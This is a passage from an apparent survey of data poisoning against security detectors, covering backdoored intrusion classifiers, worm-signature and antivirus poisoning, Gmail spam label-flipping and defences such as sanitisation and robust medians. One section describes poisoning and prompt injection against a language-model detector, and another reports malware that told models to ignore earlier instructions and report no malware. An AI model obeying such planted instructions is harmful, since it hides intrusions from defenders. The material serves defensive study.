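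In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) report effective backdoors with only 0.001% of the training data poisoned, a hundred times less than in the earlier result. They planted the backdoors in a neural network that used more than 80 features to classify each connection as harmless or as one of several attacks. The network was trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the simulated network traffic on which contamination had also harmed several anomaly detectors.

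The results at that level were modest for brute-force attacks, in which an intruder tries many passwords. The table shows how often the trigger made such an attack pass as harmless, before and after the repair described below.

| Training data poisoned | Records per million | Attacks that passed | Attacks that passed after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 10 | 28% | 3% |
| 0.002% | 20 | 79% | 1% |
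| 0.005% | 50 | 100% | 26% |
| 0.010% | 100 | 100% | 1% |
| 0.050% | 500 | 100% | 1% |

The headline figure fits some other triggers better. Triggers based on the time between packets needed very little poisoned data, while those based on a single packet rate needed much more. Combining two packet rates brought the average success rate close to 100% even at the lowest poisoning level tested. In one experiment that combined a connection's duration with the time between its packets, accuracy on clean traffic stayed at about 97%, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

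The paper gives no absolute number of poisoned records, but 0.001% is ten per million. Canale's simulated company logged about 415,000 events a day, so about four of them would be poisoned. Someone reading through the data would probably not notice them.

Changing ten records may still be difficult, because the experiments modify stored training records, whereas Severi's attacker only has to send traffic. The paper doesn't say whether the attacker changes labels. Someone who can edit ten stored records can probably edit ten thousand, so needing only ten helps the attacker mainly by making the tampering harder to notice.

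The attacker must also be able to produce the trigger during a real attack. An attacker can easily make a connection last longer by holding it open, but has less control over the time between packets coming back from a server, which depends partly on the server and the network. Changing a single value in a table can also produce a record of a connection that could not exist, such as one that lasts two seconds but has a ten-second gap between packets. Severi and colleagues designed their method around such constraints, so their figure of 0.1% is a better guide to what an outsider might need.

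### Finding and removing the hidden rule

Spelter and colleagues also propose a way to find a backdoor after training. For each feature, their program searches for the smallest change that makes a large share of attack records, such as 80%, pass as harmless. It tries adding a fixed amount, substituting a fixed value, and copying values from harmless records.

This search is not enough alone, because even a clean classifier is sensitive to some features. When the researchers poisoned the rate of returning packets, a smaller change to any one of 20 other features could also fool the classifier. So they trained a reference model with the same structure on a small set of trusted records and ran the same search on both models. A feature is suspicious if the two models respond to it very differently.

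The comparison uses two differences for each feature: one in the size of the smallest successful change and one in the highest success rate. Dividing each by its largest value for any feature gives two numbers between 0 and 1, *a* and *b*. The suspicion score is

(*a* + *b* + √(*a*² + *b*²))/3,

which can reach about 1.14. When the researchers poisoned connection duration, it scored 1.07 and the next feature 0.67. But when they poisoned the total time between returning packets, it scored 0.889, just below an unpoisoned feature at 0.914. The paper claims that the poisoned feature clearly stood out in every case, which this result contradicts. A shortlist of suspects would still be useful to an investigator.

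The defender can then delete or correct the training records that match the suspected trigger and retrain. If the original data are unavailable, the defender can instead repair the network by finding the neurons that respond most differently when the trigger is present, disabling them one by one until the backdoor stops working, and then training the network briefly on clean data.

The repair nearly eliminated the backdoor in four of the five cases in the table. In the fifth, 26% of the attacks still passed. Spelter and colleagues note that this case used the lowest level of poison at which the backdoor always worked, but one case isn't enough to tell whether that was the cause.

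Both the diagnosis and the repair need trustworthy data, which a random sample can often supply when the poison is rare. If ten records in a million are poisoned, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. Random sampling would not help against Kegelmeyer's attack, in which one label in five is false. Spelter and colleagues tested one dataset and one type of model, and an attacker who knew about the method might choose a trigger that it handles badly.

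### Teaching a defence the wrong signature

Even signatures, which do not depend on a baseline, can come from poisoned data. In the early 2000s, worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) spread faster than analysts could write signatures for them. Researchers therefore built systems that compared samples of suspicious traffic and extracted the text they shared. Newsome, Karp and Song designed one of these systems, Polygraph, for worms that change most of their content with each copy. Such a worm must keep a few bytes constant for its exploit to work, and Polygraph looked for those bytes.

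Polygraph needs a pool of suspicious traffic to learn from. One way to fill it is with a honeypot, a decoy machine that no legitimate user has reason to contact. The system can treat anything sent there as suspicious, so an outsider can add examples to the "attack" class just by connecting to the honeypot.

Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006), in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, simulated a worm that takes advantage of this. With every copy of itself, the worm sends one or two fake messages that resemble the copy but lack the constant bytes. Wenke Lee, one of Perdisci's co-authors, later described the experiment at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (2019), and argued there that practical constraints may limit attackers. Few such constraints apply to the fake messages, because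 they don't have to exploit anything and can contain almost anything.

Two of Polygraph's three signature types require a message to contain a set of text fragments, in any order for one type and in a fixed order for the other. Polygraph first groups similar messages to keep unrelated traffic from distorting the signatures, merging those whose shared text would cause the fewest false alarms. If each byte matches normal traffic by chance with probability *p*, a signature of *L* bytes causes a false alarm with probability *p*^*L*, so longer shared text appears less likely to cause one. Each fake message shares more text with its own worm copy than two worm copies share with each other, so Polygraph tends to pair the copy with the fake. The resulting signature is specific to that pair and won't match the next copy.

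The third type gives each fragment a score,

log(probability in suspicious traffic / probability in normal traffic),

and flags a message if its fragments' scores add up to more than a threshold. To defeat it, the fake messages include pieces of a phrase that appears in 5–20% of normal requests. A normal request that contains the whole phrase collects the scores of all the pieces, and can end up with a higher total than the worm. In one test, the highest threshold that caught every worm copy also flagged 11.7% of normal requests, and any higher threshold missed all the copies.

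Polygraph's developers reported that it tolerated at least 80% irrelevant traffic in the suspicious pool. Perdisci and colleagues concluded that 50% could usually defeat it if the attacker designed the traffic to do so, but their results only partly support this. With one fake message per worm copy (50% of the pool), all three signature types failed together in 44% of runs in one set of tests and 20% in another. With two fakes per copy (67% of the pool), these rates rose to 62% and 85%. The scoring signature failed in at least 90% of runs at either level, but a defender who also had the other two types would often still have had a useful signature.

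The researchers wrote their own version of Polygraph because the original was not public, and these tests used only five worm copies at a time. But the attack does not depend only on Polygraph's details. Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008), in *Limits of Learning-based Signature Generation*, derived limits on how quickly any algorithm that extracts patterns this way can find the right signature when an adversary interferes. Tolerance of random errors is therefore a poor measure of security, as it was for Kegelmeyer's trees.

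### Making the defence block legitimate traffic

An attacker can also use a signature generator to cause damage. *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) describes an attacker who gets the system to generate signatures that match legitimate traffic, so that the defence blocks its own users.

Suppose a shop's website receives orders through requests that contain the word "checkout". The attacker sends traffic that looks like a worm and includes that word in every message. If the generator uses "checkout" as the signature and the filter applies it automatically, the shop's own filter blocks customers' orders, and the attacker doesn't need to overwhelm the website with traffic.

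One safeguard is to test each new signature against a collection of normal traffic and reject any that match. In a follow-up paper, Chung and Mok argue that this does not solve the problem, and present two attacks that it cannot stop if normal traffic has certain common characteristics. If a type of request makes up one in 100,000 messages, a random collection of 100,000 messages has about a 37% chance of containing none. Such requests may still be important, for example if they are the only way to reset a password. A collection also can't include pages that the shop adds later.

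This attack is a causative availability attack in Barreno and colleagues' classification. Unlike someone poisoning a baseline, the attacker wants the defence to flag the poison. Filtering out unusual-looking messages would not keep the poison out of the training data, because those are the messages a signature generator learns from.

An analyst who reviewed each signature would probably reject "checkout", but these systems were meant to respond faster than an analyst could. The question may matter again because researchers have started using language models to write detection rules automatically. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* mentions one such system, FALCON.

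### Notes that a language model consults

That paper, from August 2026, mainly concerns a detector that uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up relevant documents and gives them to a language model along with the question. The detector's reference collection contains 2,000 notes, each of which describes a past connection and labels it as harmless or as one of nine types of attack.

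The system turns 77 measurements of each new connection into a text description. It then finds the five most similar notes by combining a keyword search with a comparison of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together for similar texts. A small language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, uses the description and the notes to classify the connection.

An attacker who adds a false note does not have to wait for the system to retrain. The language model never changes, but it rereads the collection for every judgement, so the false note can affect the next connection. Microsoft Sentinel's lookback windows are similar in that recent records directly determine the result. Once someone finds the false note, deleting it removes its influence, so repair is also quicker than for a poisoned classifier.

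The researchers assume that the attacker can add notes through an outside source, such as a threat-intelligence feed or a knowledge base shared between organisations. The attacker takes descriptions of real attacks, labels them as harmless and adds them to the collection. When a similar attack occurs, the system retrieves these notes because their descriptions match it.

The proposed defence gives each retrieved note a suspicion score and ranks suspicious notes lower. One part of the score checks whether a note is too dissimilar to the connection in question. Another compares the note's embedding with the average embedding of each class, and the score rises if a note labelled harmless is closest to the average for a type of attack. A third part checks for text that resembles instructions to the model.

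The table shows the F1 score, averaged over the ten classes, on 499 test connections. It gives the mean of three runs.

| False notes added, as a share of the collection | F1 without the defence | F1 with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.270 | 0.274 |
| 1% | 0.265 | 0.270 |
| 5% | 0.242 | 0.241 |
| 10% | 0.225 | 0.216 |
| 20% | 0.200 | 0.186 |
| 30% | 0.167 | 0.154 |

With 5% or more false notes, the detector did no better with the defence than without it, and slightly worse at the higher levels. The abstract reports 57% "recovery" at 30% poisoning, which means the defended score was 57% of the clean score, but the undefended score was 62% of it. The researchers acknowledge that the defence can lower scores and explain that moving suspicious notes down can also displace useful ones. A simpler defence, which removed notes that were not similar enough to the connection, did even worse.

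The detector was also weak before any poisoning. On the same test connections, XGBoost, a standard tree-based classifier, scored 0.68. In a separate test on 200 connections, the five retrieved notes included one of the correct class only 19% of the time. Five random notes would have done so about 41% of the time, because the collection is evenly divided among ten classes. This suggests the retrieved notes often all came from the same wrong class. A system that was better at finding relevant notes might lose more accuracy to poisoning, because it would start with more, or it might benefit more from the defence.

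Adding only one or two false notes had no measurable effect on the average score. This is reassuring about indiscriminate attacks, but an attacker with one intrusion to hide needs the defence to miss only that connection, not the other 498. The paper cites CorruptRAG, an attack on retrieval systems in which a single document written for a particular question often succeeded. The researchers did not test notes written for one planned intrusion, or notes written to be close to the average for harmless traffic, which might evade the defence.

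### Instructions hidden in the notes

The same study tested prompt injection, in which text the model should treat as information contains instructions for it. The researchers added one of five messages, such as a claim that an administrator had approved the traffic, to a retrieved note. The message changed the model's answer to the one the attacker wanted in only 0.6–2.4% of cases when the model also read four clean notes, but in 35–55% of cases when the altered note was the only one.

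The other notes therefore protected the model far better than the defence did. With a single note, changing the ranking has no effect. With five, the defence lowered the F1 score for three of the five messages, in one case from 0.24 to 0.16, because it also changed the order of the clean notes. The defence never deletes the suspicious text, so the model can still read it. These figures come from one small, older language model and might be quite different for a newer one.

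An attacker would need to edit a note to plant such an instruction in this detector. Sending traffic from outside would not be enough, because the system writes its descriptions from numerical measurements. But many logs contain text that outsiders choose, such as web addresses, file names and email subjects. If a detector copied that text into its notes, an outsider could plant instructions there by sending an email.

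The system takes about 1.9 seconds to process each connection, so one copy could handle about 45,000 a day, while a large network produces millions. The researchers recommend placing it behind a conventional classifier, because it is less accurate than one and raises too many false alarms to work alone. The language model would then receive only the connections the first classifier passed on, so a backdoor in that classifier could keep an attack from reaching the language model.

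## Has anyone done this outside the laboratory?

In almost every attack described so far, researchers chose the target, the data and the attacker's powers. Frincke said in 2017 that attacks on what a defence learns were beginning to appear. The public record contains such attacks on spam filters and antivirus software, but there appears to be no publicly confirmed case, in 2026 or earlier, of an attacker deliberately poisoning a network baseline.

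### Attacks that the operators confirmed

On 6 March 2013, somebody fed hundreds of altered files into the automated systems behind Microsoft's antivirus software. The files were harmless but contained fragments of the patterns that antivirus products use to recognise malware. The next day, according to Jia and Batchelder's *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (2013), Microsoft's software began identifying a Brother printer installer, an Epson service and a small utility program as malicious. Microsoft corrected the error within eight hours, but hundreds of thousands of customers had problems before then.

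Antivirus companies receive far more suspicious files than people can examine, so programs classify many of them and write signatures for them. Microsoft's programs took altered copies of genuine software for disguised malware and wrote signatures that also matched the originals. Chung and Mok had described this kind of attack in 2006, when they showed how a signature generator could learn to block legitimate traffic.

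In *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, Batchelder and Jia (2013) count about 300 altered files up to 12 April and about 2,000 junk files from 29 April onwards. They assumed the sender was looking for weaknesses, first in the automation and then in the signatures. The second batch nearly caused another false alarm. Two of the files also got into the August test collection of AV-Test, a laboratory that compares antivirus products, so companies had a reason to flag files they might have known were junk.

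Other companies had similar trouble. An August 2015 Reuters report, carried by iTnews as *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, quotes a former chief technology officer of AVG as saying that bad samples had arrived in about four waves a year for four years. Avast found many doctored network drivers. Nobody has publicly established who was responsible.

Google has confirmed attacks of a different kind, on Gmail's spam filter, which learns from users' reports that a message is or isn't spam. Bursztein (2018) writes in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly report huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts of this kind between late November 2017 and early 2018. The spammers were flipping labels, as Kegelmeyer did in his experiment, but they needed only Gmail accounts, not access to Google's databases.

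Bursztein doesn't say whether any of the four attempts changed what the filter let through. Google evidently noticed them, so the reports must have been conspicuous, but it might have missed smaller campaigns.

People in the industry had argued for years about whether spammers could poison a filter. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) examined one version of the idea, put forward by the email-security company Postini, in which spammers add ordinary words to their messages. Some of the messages get through, and when users correct the mistake, the filter learns to treat the ordinary words as signs of spam. The Gmail case is better evidence than such claims because the operator saw the attempts in its own data.

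Later writers often rely on the same case. Kaspersky Lab, a Russian security company, cites it on its research site, Securelist, to argue that poisoning is far more dangerous than evasion for one of its own spam models, which outsiders cannot query directly. This is an informed opinion about the risk, but it does not document a second incident.

### What researchers found on VirusTotal

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public collection of attacks on AI systems, includes a poisoning case on VirusTotal. VirusTotal is a Google service that collects suspicious files and shares information about them with security companies. Researchers at McAfee noticed an unusual number of reports of one family of ransomware, which is malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Many samples had arrived within a short time, all with the same compile time and with code that was 74% to 98% similar. The researchers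 concluded that somebody had used a code-rewriting program to turn one original into many variants.

An earlier version of the entry, *added VirusTotal case-study*, credits the report to Christiaan Beek and his McAfee team. According to that version, several companies began to classify the variants as the ransomware even though most of the variants wouldn't run, and the variants poisoned the data used to train models to identify this family.

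The last claim is the weakest. Neither version names a model that became less accurate, and the current entry lists no references. Nobody knows who uploaded the files or why, so the uploader may have been trying out the rewriting program. The case supports the narrower conclusion that a stranger put misleading samples into a shared collection and several companies accepted them.

A more recent case in the collection resembles the hidden instructions in the previous section. In June 2025, Check Point Research reported malware called Skynet that contained a message telling language models to ignore their earlier instructions and answer that they had detected no malware. The message didn't work on the models Check Point tested, and the malware seemed unfinished. Even if the message had worked, this would have been evasion, not poisoning.

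### The accusation against Kaspersky

Menn (2015), in *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals*, reported for Reuters that two former Kaspersky Lab employees had accused the company of sabotaging rivals' products. They said that over more than ten years, and mostly between 2009 and 2013, its engineers had inserted bad code into common software files and sent them anonymously to VirusTotal so that rival products would flag the original files too. They said the targets included Microsoft, AVG and Avast, and that co-founder Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks because he thought smaller companies were copying his software.

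The company denied the allegations, which Eugene Kaspersky (2015) called sensational and false in *The abracadabra of anonymous sources*. Kaspersky Lab (2015) said that it had itself been a victim in 2012, when an unknown source uploaded bad files to VirusTotal, and that antivirus companies had met privately in Berlin in October 2013 to discuss the attacks. It added that the culprit was still unknown.

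Two weeks later, Reuters published excerpts from emails. In one dated 23 July 2009, quoted by Lincoln Daily News, Eugene Kaspersky wrote of a growing desire to "smack them with their falses" (false alarms). On 28 August, Kaspersky Lab (2015) replied that the emails might not be genuine and repeated its denial.

The evidence does not settle whether Kaspersky was responsible. Microsoft, AVG and Avast all confirmed that someone had tried to induce false alarms, but Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer incident. The accusation rests on two anonymous sources and some disputed emails. Even if genuine, the emails would show anger rather than an attack. Boris Sharov, who ran Kaspersky's main Russian competitor, Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that he was not convinced and questioned the timing of the story.

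Nobody disputes that Kaspersky took part in an open experiment, which it publicised in 2010. VirusTotal received ten harmless files and was told that Kaspersky considered them malicious. Within a week and a half, up to 14 companies were flagging them. Reuters wrote that Kaspersky made the files, while KrebsOnSecurity credits a German computer magazine. In a similar experiment, Dr.Web sent a testing laboratory slightly modified clean files and explained that they were clean. Seven products flagged them at once, and about half of all products did so a week later, although Dr.Web itself had never flagged them.

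These experiments are useful no matter who carried out the later attacks. A defender who trains a classifier on labels from several companies may treat 14 matching verdicts as strong confirmation. If 13 of the companies copied the first, the 14 verdicts are no stronger evidence than one, and an attacker has to fool only one company. Batchelder described the cause to Reuters: "our systems were based on trust."

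### Why the lack of cases proves little

Most of the confirmed attacks came to light because they produced false alarms. For example, customers called Microsoft when their printer software stopped working. An attacker who wants a theft to look normal tries to avoid raising any alarm, so a successful attack gives nobody a reason to investigate. The public record will therefore underrepresent attacks that stop a defence from detecting intrusions, compared with those that disrupt it.

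Even if defenders find the intruder later, they still have to show that a contaminated baseline helped the intruder avoid detection. They would need the old training data, the model trained on it and a way to work out what that model would have flagged without the intruder's activity. A detector with a rolling window may have discarded both the data and the model. Without them, a case of contamination looks the same as an ordinary missed intrusion, and investigators will probably report it as one.

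Microsoft's experience suggests that this question can be hard to answer, even for experts who know what to look for. After the attacks of 2013, Batchelder and Jia searched three months of records for signs that someone had used Microsoft's products to attack a chosen victim. They found six suspicious events but nothing conclusive. They also looked for false reports from customers' computers and found none.

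The absence of public cases rules out little if few poisoned baselines are ever recognised and published. Suppose that each one has a 1% chance of being recognised and published, independently of the others. If attackers had poisoned 50 baselines, the chance of seeing no public case would be 0.99^50, or about 61%. It would fall to 5% at about 300 poisoned baselines. The 1% is invented, and nobody knows the real figure. The calculation also gives no reason to believe that even one such attack has happened.

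Accidental contamination, by contrast, needs only an intruder who stays long enough. MITRE lists an espionage case from July 2025 in which the intruder had been on the compromised system for several months. Many of the lookback windows described earlier would have fallen entirely within that stay. It is not publicly known whether any detector on that system learned from the intruder's activity, but the conditions for this do occur in practice.

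### Would a real attacker bother?

There is still reason to doubt that poisoning is common, because attackers have easier methods. Hoffman (2021), in *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition*, observes that they tend to choose whatever is easiest. They will avoid learned defences altogether if they can, for example by tricking an employee into giving up a password. Someone with a valid password can copy its owner's habits, and someone with control of a machine may be able to switch off its logging. A thief can also stay below the existing threshold, as in the upload example.

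Evading a finished model can also be easy. Researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber found sequences of characters that Cylance's machine-learning antivirus product strongly associated with harmless files. When they attached such a sequence to 384 malicious files, the product classified 84% of them as harmless. Cylance disputed that the method was universal and said it had soon fixed the flaw.

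Repeated attempts may be enough even without such a discovery. Hoffman cites Sven Krasser, chief scientist of the security company CrowdStrike, who pointed out that an attacker with 500 tries has a better than 99% chance of getting past a detector that catches 99% of attacks. The chance is 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3%. This assumes that the tries are independent and that nobody reacts to the roughly 495 failures, so it overstates an attacker's chances against an alert defender. But defenders can't react to failures they never see, as when an attacker tests malware privately on a bought copy of the product.

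Laboratory studies can also give attackers unrealistic advantages. In the experiments described earlier, some attackers knew every weight of a neural network and others edited stored training records. Hoffman warns that success in an experiment differs from success against a competent defender. He writes that an intruder might interact with a detector until it classifies the intruder's presence as normal, but that competent defenders will watch for this, and that the place where a company develops its models may be an easier target.

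This criticism applies to some kinds of data much more than to others. The confirmed cases all involve defences that accept large amounts of data from strangers. The spammers who attacked Gmail needed only accounts, and whoever attacked Microsoft only had to submit files. Neither attack required seeing inside the system, and the Microsoft attacker seems to have learned about it by trial and error.

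A baseline for a single office computer is different, because somebody who controls the computer already has much of what poisoning would help them get. But an established intruder who contaminates a baseline by accident makes no extra effort to do so, so the argument about easier methods does not apply.

### What CSET expected

The January 2021 paper by Hoffman, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), mainly concerns what states might do to each other. He calls this speculative and a possible worst case, and doesn't estimate how likely it is. He argues that if learned defences become good enough to matter, states will have reasons to break into each other's networks early, to study those defences or sabotage them during development. They might poison shared collections of malware. They might also make systems flag legitimate files until defenders stop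 trusting those systems.

Two of these forecasts closely resemble earlier incidents. The 2013 attacks made Microsoft's products flag legitimate files, and the VirusTotal case involved a shared collection of malware. Hoffman adds the possibility that a government would do this as part of a conflict, but there appears to be no confirmed public example of that. The earlier cases make the methods credible, but do not show whether a state would prefer these methods to stealing passwords.

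A second paper from December 2021, Hoffman's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, explains why shared data could make the effort worthwhile. An antivirus company may train one model on data from many customers and use it to protect a government network as well. Activity on an unrelated customer's network then affects the government's defence, so an attacker could influence a well-guarded target through a poorly guarded one. One successful attack could also weaken every customer's defence. This changes the comparison of effort that sceptics rely on, because a stolen password usually gives access to only one organisation.

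### How prepared are defenders?

The available survey evidence is more useful for estimating how many organisations use learned defences than for judging whether they could cope with poisoned data. In a survey that the security company ESET published in February 2019, 82% of respondents from American, British and German businesses said their company used a security product with some form of machine learning. Hoffman, who cites the figure, gives no sample size and notes that companies' use of the term in marketing makes it hard to tell how much they depend on the technology. The 25 practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) are too few to represent the profession, but their accounts of checking false alarms by hand suggest that many teams would have little time to examine training data as well.

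The antivirus industry provides a more concrete example. According to Batchelder and Jia, in 2013 the industry knew how to protect its automated systems from overload, break-ins and leaks, but had not prepared for attacks made through the data those systems processed. Microsoft then changed how its programs wrote signatures, began to monitor customers' reports for anomalies and joined a working group with other companies. By 2015, security executives told Reuters that false alarms had become much less of a problem, partly because companies had become less willing to accept a competitor's verdict without checking. The companies made these changes after customers complained, but customers would see nothing to complain about if a system missed an intruder because its baseline included the intruder's activity as normal.

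## Which learning methods resist poisoned data?

Defenders may never notice a poisoned baseline, so researchers have looked for learning methods that limit the damage in advance. Some methods remove suspect records before training, some use statistics that a few extreme values cannot change much, and some restrict how quickly a detector adapts. Each method depends on assumptions about the attacker, and most fail against an attacker who can violate them.

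### Voting on the training data

Sanitisation, the removal of suspect records from training data, seems circular because a defender needs a working detector to find the suspect records and clean data to train that detector. In *Casting out Demons*, Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues (2008) avoid this problem by assuming that any particular attack appears only briefly. A worm, for instance, may flood a network for a few hours before administrators patch or disconnect the infected machines.

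Their method cuts the training period into slices of a few hours and trains a small detector, called a micro-model, on each slice. Every micro-model then labels every packet in the data to be cleaned, using 0 for normal and 1 for abnormal. A packet's score is the average of these labels, which can give more weight to micro-models trained on more packets. The method discards packets that score above a threshold, *V*, and trains the final detector on the rest.

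Suppose there are 100 equally weighted micro-models and *V* is 0.35. If an attack occurred in five slices, the five micro-models trained on them classify it as normal. The other 95 classify it as abnormal, so its score is 0.95 and the method discards it. If the same attack occurred in 70 slices, only 30 micro-models classify it as abnormal, and the score of 0.30 is too low to remove it. In general, an attack present in a share *q* of the slices scores 1 − *q*, so the method keeps it if *q* is at least 1 − *V*, or 65% in this example.

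Cretu and colleagues tested the method on 500 hours of traffic to three servers. They built 100 micro-models from the first 300 hours, cleaned the next 100 hours, and kept the rest for testing. They used Anagram and PAYL, two of the systems that Kloft and Laskov's ball model describes.

| Detector and server | Attack packets found, before → after cleaning | False alarm rate, before → after cleaning |
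|---|---|---|
| Anagram, first web server | 0% → 100% | 0.07% → 0.10% |
| Anagram, second web server | 0% → 100% | 0.01% → 0.34% |
| Anagram, mailing-list server | 0% → 100% | 0.04% → 0.10% |
| PAYL, first web server | 0% → 77% | 0.84% → 6.64% |
| PAYL, second web server | 40% → 61% | 6.02% → 10.43% |
| PAYL, mailing-list server | 64% → 87% | 64.14% → 2.40% |

Before cleaning, Anagram missed every attack because it had learned the same attacks from its training data. Cleaning fixed this but usually increased false alarms. On the first web server, Anagram's false-alarm rate of 0.10% meant about 775 false alarms in 100 hours, alongside 99 attack packets. PAYL's rate of 6.64% meant about 51,000. Cretu and colleagues suggest sending flagged packets to a closely monitored copy of the server rather than to an analyst. The copy can check automatically whether the packets do harm.

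The results are also somewhat better than a defender could expect in practice, because they use the values of *V* that gave the best detection. A defender could identify those values only by knowing which packets are attacks.

The method's main weakness is persistent poison. When the researchers put one of the attack packets into every slice and into the data to be cleaned, Anagram's detection rate fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%. An attacker would need only about a hundred copies, among millions of packets, to reach every slice. An established intruder whose program contacts the same outside server every hour would poison every slice without intending to.

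However, the poison works only if its samples resemble each other. In another test, the researchers put 20 pieces of attack code into each slice, all from a program that rewrites such code so that every copy is different. The micro-models still rejected new copies, because the copies had too little in common for a micro-model to learn from a few of them.

Voting also removes rare, harmless activity. Monthly maintenance, for example, might fall into only one or two slices, so the vote would discard it and the final detector would flag it next time.

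To deal with persistent poison, Cretu and colleagues propose that several sites share models of the traffic they discarded. An attack that is constant at one site may have been brief at another, where voting removed it. In tests with one poisoned server and two clean ones, detection on the poisoned server rose from about 50% to 100%. Subtracting the other sites' discarded patterns took less than half a minute but raised the false alarm rate to as much as 0.71%, because traffic that is unusual at one site can be normal at another. Rechecking the training packets one by one avoided the extra false alarms but took 11 to 33 minutes.

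Sharing doesn't help with an intrusion that only one organisation has experienced, since no other site has discarded anything like it. A dishonest participant could also describe a competitor's normal traffic as abnormal.

### Rejecting records that do harm

A defender with some trusted examples can instead test how each new record affects the detector. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) call this "reject on negative impact" in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They developed it for SpamBayes, a spam filter that learns from labelled email, after finding that an attacker could easily ruin the filter by sending spam containing tens of thousands of common words. The filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam. When such messages made up 1% of the training data, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate email.

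To check a new message, the defence draws 20 messages at random for training and 50 for testing. It trains one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new message, then compares their errors on the test messages. It repeats this with five different draws and rejects the new message if, on average, it makes the results much worse.

In a small test, each attack message caused at least 6.8 additional errors on legitimate email on average, while the most harmful of 120 ordinary spam messages caused 4.4. A threshold between those values caught every attack message and rejected no ordinary ones. The method depends on tiny training sets, because one message has a visible effect among 21 but almost none among 10,000.

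The procedure takes a lot of computation on network data because each new record requires at least five extra rounds of training. A company with 415,000 events a day, like the one Canale simulated, would need more than two million rounds a day. To protect an anomaly detector, the defender also has to include attacks in the trusted examples, because poison that widens a baseline makes the detector miss attacks without causing new false alarms.

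Nelson and colleagues found that the defence fails against a focused attack. For example, a company that wants to stop a customer from receiving a competitor's bid could send the customer spam containing words that the bid will probably include, such as the competitor's name and products. The defence accepts this spam because it has little effect on how the filter classifies the test messages, none of which resembles the bid. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words in a target message, the attack changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets.

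An attacker who wants to hide one planned intrusion has the same advantage. Apruzzese, Ferretti and colleagues object in *Addressing Adversarial Attacks Against Security Systems Based on Machine Learning* (2019) that some sanitisation methods assume each poisoned example significantly affects training. This assumption fails when an attacker adds only a few examples to avoid particular detections. It also fails for gradual poisoning. In Kloft and Laskov's model with a window of 1,000 points, each poison point moves the centre by a thousandth of a radius, which is too little to detect by testing one record at a time.

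### Poison designed to pass the filter

Most other forms of sanitisation look for outliers. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning, explains that these defences rely on poison looking different from the rest of the training data. Some also need a separate set of clean data for comparison.

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) presented three new attacks that took the filter into account. They evaded a wide range of filters, including those based on nearest neighbours and on distance from the average of a class. None of the existing attacks it tested could get past the filters, but those attacks had not been designed to evade them.

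*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) explains that an attacker can keep poisoned points from looking like outliers by placing them near one another, so that each has close neighbours. In Ozbek and colleagues' tests, clusters of similar attack readings misled the nearest-neighbour detector in the same way, though nobody had designed them to.

Recent work has mostly made sanitisation more practical. DUAD and NeuTraLAD, two of the detectors in the contamination experiments described earlier, need a rough estimate of the share of contaminated data, which a defender rarely has. *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its method trains an autoencoder on the contaminated data and measures how similar each record is to its reconstruction at several early stages of training. These scores tend to follow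 similar paths for harmless records, while most contaminated records have paths with few others nearby. The method removes the records with isolated paths, and any type of detector can then train on the rest.

Cleaning the training data this way raised the F1 score by an average of 11.2% across ten datasets and eight detectors, and in the best case removed all the contamination. Because the cleaning happens before training, a defender can change detectors without redesigning the defence. But the method treats every anomaly in the training data as harmful, and Masakuna and colleagues acknowledge that some rare records may be useful. It also assumes contaminated records are sparse. An intruder who does the same thing every day could produce many records with similar paths, which might make the records look normal.

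Attackers may also prepare for the filter. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš et al., 2026) studies a malware detector that learns from a continuous supply of outside files. An ensemble of models decides which files the detector can learn from and which need manual analysis. The attacker uses public data and a substitute model to create files meant to pass this check and then poison the detector. Testing a filter without this kind of attacker gives little evidence of its security.

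### Medians instead of means

A defender can also keep every record and reduce the influence of extreme values. ANTIDOTE did this for a backbone network, and the same idea works for a single office computer.

In the earlier example, a computer normally uploads about 50 MB a day, and an intruder steals another 60 MB on some days. A robust baseline replaces the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation, multiplied by 1.4826 to make it comparable to the standard deviation.

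If the thefts happen on 10% of days, the median rises only from 50 MB to 51.4 MB. The median absolute deviation is 7.7 MB, or 11.4 MB after scaling, so the alarm level is 51.4 + 3 × 11.4, or about 86 MB. The detector catches more than 99% of the 110 MB days, most of which the earlier baseline missed.

| Days with a theft | Alarm level, mean and standard deviation | Alarm level, median and median absolute deviation |
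|---|---|---|
| None | 80 MB | 80 MB |
| 10% | 118 MB | 86 MB |
| 20% | 140 MB | 95 MB |
| 30% | 156 MB | 111 MB |
| 40% | 167 MB | 146 MB |
| 50% | 175 MB | 213 MB |
| All | 140 MB | 140 MB |

The median has a breakdown point of 50%, meaning that outliers can't move it arbitrarily far until they make up half of the data. The detector can still miss many thefts below that point. With thefts on 30% of days, the alarm level is 111 MB and about half of the thefts go undetected. But the median does guarantee protection against very large thefts. At 30%, the level stays at 111 MB even if the intruder takes 1,000 MB at a time, so those days still raise an alarm, whereas a level based on the mean and standard deviation would miss them.

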